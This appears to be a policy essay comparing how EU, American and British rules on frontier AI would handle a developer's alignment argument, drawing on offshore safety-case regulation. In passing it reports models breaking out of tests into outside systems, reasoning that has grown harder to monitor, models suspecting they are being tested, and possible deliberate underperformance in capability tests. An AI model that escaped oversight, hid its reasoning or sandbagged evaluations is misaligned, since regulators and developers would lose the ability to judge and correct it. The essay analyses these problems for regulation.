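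So far these steps have used the mildest of the three powers. The AI Office can ask a company how it monitors its models without deciding whether any model is safe enough. The Act also may not cover the most serious incident, in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI had not released this one. If the exemption applies, the AI Office can judge a model report about a product but not the testing and development before release, when some of the danger now arises.

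The AI Office also depends on companies to tell it what has happened. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, which would give the AI Office access closer to METR's at Anthropic.

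### Enforcing definitions that companies wrote

Martino Lena complains that the AI Office is enforcing the law using definitions it has little power over, a complaint that better access would not resolve. The Code specifies the stages at which a company must disclose something, but the company largely decides what is relevant and how to describe it. Even where the Code demands a justification, as it does for acceptance criteria, the company has some discretion over how much to justify.

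Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 50 tasks out of 100, refuses 30 and fails 20. It scores 80 per cent by OpenAI's rule, 50 per cent if refusals count as failures, and 71 per cent if the testers leave them out. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one. But a company whose higher tier began at 75 per cent could keep this model out of that tier by choosing either of the other rules, and a reader might mistake the choice for a technical detail.

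In another example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. It released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. The company therefore chose how much monitorability to give up and relied mainly on alignment, which is the property outsiders find hardest to check.

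Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's life at which a company has to make a value judgment, such as when to stop testing. She prefers this to fixed safety standards, which she considers overly optimistic for a technology that moves this fast. Companies would have to explain their choice at each point, and officials could compare them and challenge the outliers. HSE's assessment templates do something similar for offshore operators.

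The proposal would make provider-written criteria easier to question, but HSE has templates and can also compare an operator's standard with relevant good practice and apply the ALARP test. The AI Office might learn from the list that one company tolerates ten times as much risk as another, but it would still have no official figure to show that either was wrong.

### What American states require developers to publish

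California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report summarising its assessment of those risks. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send that office summaries of how it assesses risk from models it uses internally.

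The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks these rules, ignores its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. No official can reject a framework for being too weak. For example, the attorney general can sue a developer for running 300 tests for deception after promising 500, but not for promising only 10, even if 10 tests provide little evidence.

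New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Prescriptive rules could not keep up with Britain's offshore industry in the 1970s either. Cullen's solution was to make operators persuade the regulator that their installations were safe, whereas these states only require developers to disclose information.

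The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows what to require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Developers, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims.

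Ziosi and colleagues think the results of SB 53 will depend heavily on early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. They don't think SB 53 should be California's final measure on AI, and they want the state to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

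The phrase "trust but verify" can cover two different checks. A verifier might check that a developer ran the tests it described, which requires records and access, or that the tests were good enough to show that the model is safe, which requires a standard. An HSE inspector does the first on a visit to a platform, and an assessor does the second before HSE accepts the safety case. SB 53 is much better suited to the first kind of check.

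Two new California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for risk, and a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations of 18 November 2026 that go further. Under them, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Governor Gavin Newsom argued against letting companies regulate themselves.

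These recommendations are not law. Even if California adopts them all, the shutdown power would be for emergencies. An official who merely found an alignment argument unconvincing would need to show that the developer had missed one of the state's standards, so the official's power to act would depend largely on whether and how those standards address alignment.

### The tests in the federal proposals

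The US federal government currently relies on an agreement with the companies. In December, its AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. An auditor can tell the company that hired it that a safety argument is weak, as QinetiQ could with the Nimrod, but the accord contains no legal test for anyone to apply.

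Three bills before Congress would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). An unsigned proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would instead sort models into official hazard levels.

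| Proposal | What the regulator would decide | Who would examine the model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Whether a model is dangerous enough to block, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Whether to approve a model before its release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Whether a model meets government safety standards, and whether it seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the company |
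| Hazard-scale framework | Whether the safeguards match the model's hazard level | Federal examiners inside the company |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to British practice, because developers would need approval to release a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could release a model unless the government stopped them, which leaves more of the burden on officials. The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, similar to the limits OpenAI has proposed. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once.

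Fines are another way to enforce a standard. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have introduced a separate bill for an AI Safety Board, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a single violation would cost about $91 million over a year. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could probably afford that. In Europe, it could be fined up to $600 million on the same turnover.

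All these plans need a regulator that can refuse powerful people. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's existing AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer's argument might then be judged on political as well as technical grounds. Critics of Britain's offshore regime had a similar worry before Piper Alpha.

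### Replacing judgment with hazard levels

The November framework would leave the least to an examiner's discretion. Federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. They would model the scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have to test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Britain took eight years to issue its detailed offshore rules, although engineers understood offshore technology much better than they understand AI.

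Biosafety levels work because a laboratory usually knows which organism it has and how that organism spreads. Similar levels might be possible for cyberattacks, since testers can measure which networks a model can break into. For loss of control, the agencies would have to choose what the levels measure. If they chose capability alone, examiners would not have to decide whether a model was aligned. Every model able to evade a given kind of monitor would need the same safeguards, however well it behaved.

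That would avoid the dispute over evidence, but the safeguards would have to hold against a model that was trying to escape. AISI's tests suggest that this is getting harder, and at some level there may be no adequate safeguard to put on the list. Developers would then ask for a lower level by arguing that their model is aligned, and the examiner would again have to judge the argument. A model that deliberately underperformed in capability tests could also be assigned too low a level.

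The framework would give examiners full access to facilities and models, but it doesn't specify whether they could stop a release. Its penalties for companies that conceal risks or ignore warning signs apply to AI for military and intelligence work. An examiner who found a company's safeguards two levels too weak might therefore need another law to keep the model off the market.

### Britain's missing regulator

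Britain invented most of the methods that other countries are borrowing, but it has no frontier AI law under which to use them. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons, writes that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government has not introduced that legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave it powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them by October.

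The British government's general policy is to regulate AI where people use it. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, repeated this in April in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), which gives AISI the job of building an evidence base on the risks. The policy works for a neural network in a nuclear power station, because ONR already regulates the station, but a general-purpose model has no such regulator. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates their work.

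AISI tests models before and after release, but it cannot require developers to give it access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute did get a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

In September Narayan updated Parliament on the summer's incidents (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026), and the government announced a team to respond to such events. The team may help limit the damage, but its creation gives nobody the authority to examine a model beforehand.

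On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI and makes recommendations on each. Filling five of them would provide most of a safety case regime: a definition of acceptable risk, a legal right of access to models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wants controls on training and on models used internally, two areas where the European law is in doubt.

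The committee values AISI's research but stresses that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model. If Parliament created the new powers, it would have good reason to give them to a separate body, since developers let AISI test unreleased models partly because it can't punish them for the results. But a regulator without AISI's staff would struggle to understand an alignment argument, so the two would have to work closely together.

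The committee is firmer on acceptable risk than either European or American law. It thinks the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, must decide what risk is acceptable. It also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which resembles the general duties in the 1974 Act on workplace safety. This duty would need a limit like "reasonably practicable", since no developer can rule out every harm from a general-purpose model.

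The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so a reply would be due by mid-January 2027. The nearest thing to a reply is an earlier letter, dated 23 September, in which Narayan (2026) told the committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, that ministers were keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". The letter doesn't commit the government to any of them.

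Even a strong British regulator would have limited reach. The committee points out that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could keep a model from British customers, but could not make a company in California stop training it. It also could not recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, once copies had spread.

### Starting with principles and moving to rules

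*From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, considers how specific such laws should be. It contrasts a principle, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, with a rule that requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. The trade-offs are much the same as those between prescriptive and goal-setting regulation. Schuett and colleagues add that principles suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would best serve its aim.

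They recommended that governments start with principles, have regulators closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up those regulators' capacity. They expected regulation to become more rule-based over time. They based this advice on the assumptions that the risks were poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices were still new, and that developers were best placed to improve them.

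The AI Act and SB 53 both let developers choose their methods, but the Commission could not enforce its rules for the first year, and no California official can reject a framework. Developers have therefore had the freedom of principles-based regulation without the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues thought should accompany it.

Their first two assumptions still describe alignment well. The third looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when it emerged that OpenAI had misjudged what its own model could do and that Anthropic had missed break-ins by its models for months. Developers may still be best placed to invent safeguards, because they have the models and most of the specialists. But the incidents show that this doesn't make them reliable judges of whether their safeguards are working.

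The move towards rules has begun, with California's recommendations, the standards in the draft SAFE AI Act and the proposed hazard levels. It has come sooner than we would expect from the argument for it. Britain's guidance on reactor software grew out of a real decision, at Sizewell B, but AI regulators are writing their rules mainly in response to incidents, and no law in force has yet required them to accept or refuse an argument about alignment.

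### One alignment argument under each law

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model that is too capable for safeguards alone to make it safe. The developer argues that the model is aligned. In 5,000 tests that gave it a chance to deceive people or disobey, it did neither. A detector that monitors its internal activity found no sign of a hidden motive, and people have used a similar, weaker model for eight months without serious trouble. But in 60 per cent of the tests, the new model wrote in its reasoning that it might be being tested.

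The developer thinks a misaligned model would have had a 1 per cent chance of passing all this. An official who reads the argument puts the chance at 80 per cent, because the model so often suspected a test. Neither can prove their figure. Both were 90 per cent sure beforehand that the model was aligned. By the formula used earlier for updating on a passed test, the developer should now put the chance of misalignment at about 0.1 per cent, and the official at about 8 per cent. The developer's own limit is 1 per cent, so the model meets it only on the developer's estimate.

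In the European Union, the official could use Article 91 to ask how the developer arrived at 1 per cent, then Article 92 to have experts test the model. If those tests revealed deception, the AI Office would have strong grounds to act. If they found none, the office would face the same problem as the developer, because the model might have recognised the new tests too. The Act lets the Commission seek mitigation when an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, and the developer would argue in court that an inability to rule out misalignment does not meet that threshold.

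The AI Office might do better to challenge the developer's risk assessment rather than the model. It could fine a developer that ignored its model's suspicions, arguing that the developer had not properly assessed the risk, as Article 55 requires. HSE can refuse a safety case for a deficient demonstration on much the same reasoning, but the European model could already be on sale during the dispute.

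A California official could do much less. If the developer had published its framework, followed it and told the truth, it would have complied with SB 53 regardless of the 8 per cent. The attorney general could sue only over a violation, such as failing to allow for models that recognise tests when the framework had promised to do so. Officials in New York and Illinois would probably be in a similar position.

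At the federal level, an auditor hired under the White House accord could report the weakness to the developer, which could release the model anyway. The bills would change this to different degrees:

- Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval, and the model would stay unreleased while the two sides disagreed. An American court could still ask whether the refusal was arbitrary, so the official would need to explain the 80 per cent.
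- The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block the model if it missed a government standard or seemed unacceptably dangerous. An 8 per cent chance of misalignment in a very capable model might well qualify, but somebody would have to defend that figure.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could block the model if it was dangerous. Without a binding standard, the developer would have more room to argue that doubt about a model is not evidence of danger.
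- An examiner using the hazard scale could ignore both estimates if the levels depended only on capability. The question would be whether the developer had the safeguards for that level, and this developer has already conceded that safeguards alone are not enough.

In Britain today, AISI could test the model if the developer let it, and tell ministers what it found, but nobody could forbid the release on safety grounds. If Parliament filled the gaps the committee identified and put the burden of proof on developers, a regulator could refuse the model because the evidence was insufficient, as HSE can with an oil platform. Ministers would set the limit on acceptable risk, perhaps at 1 per cent, but the regulator would still have to choose between risk estimates of 0.1 and 8 per cent.

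The developer could also choose not to release the model and use it only for its own research, as Anthropic did with Model 2. The AI Office would then first have to establish that the EU AI Act applied. California would receive a summary of the developer's own risk assessment. The developer would not need a licence that covers only release, as in the MONITOR Act. Of the three bills, only the draft SAFE AI Act would clearly send government evaluators in before the company's staff began using the model.
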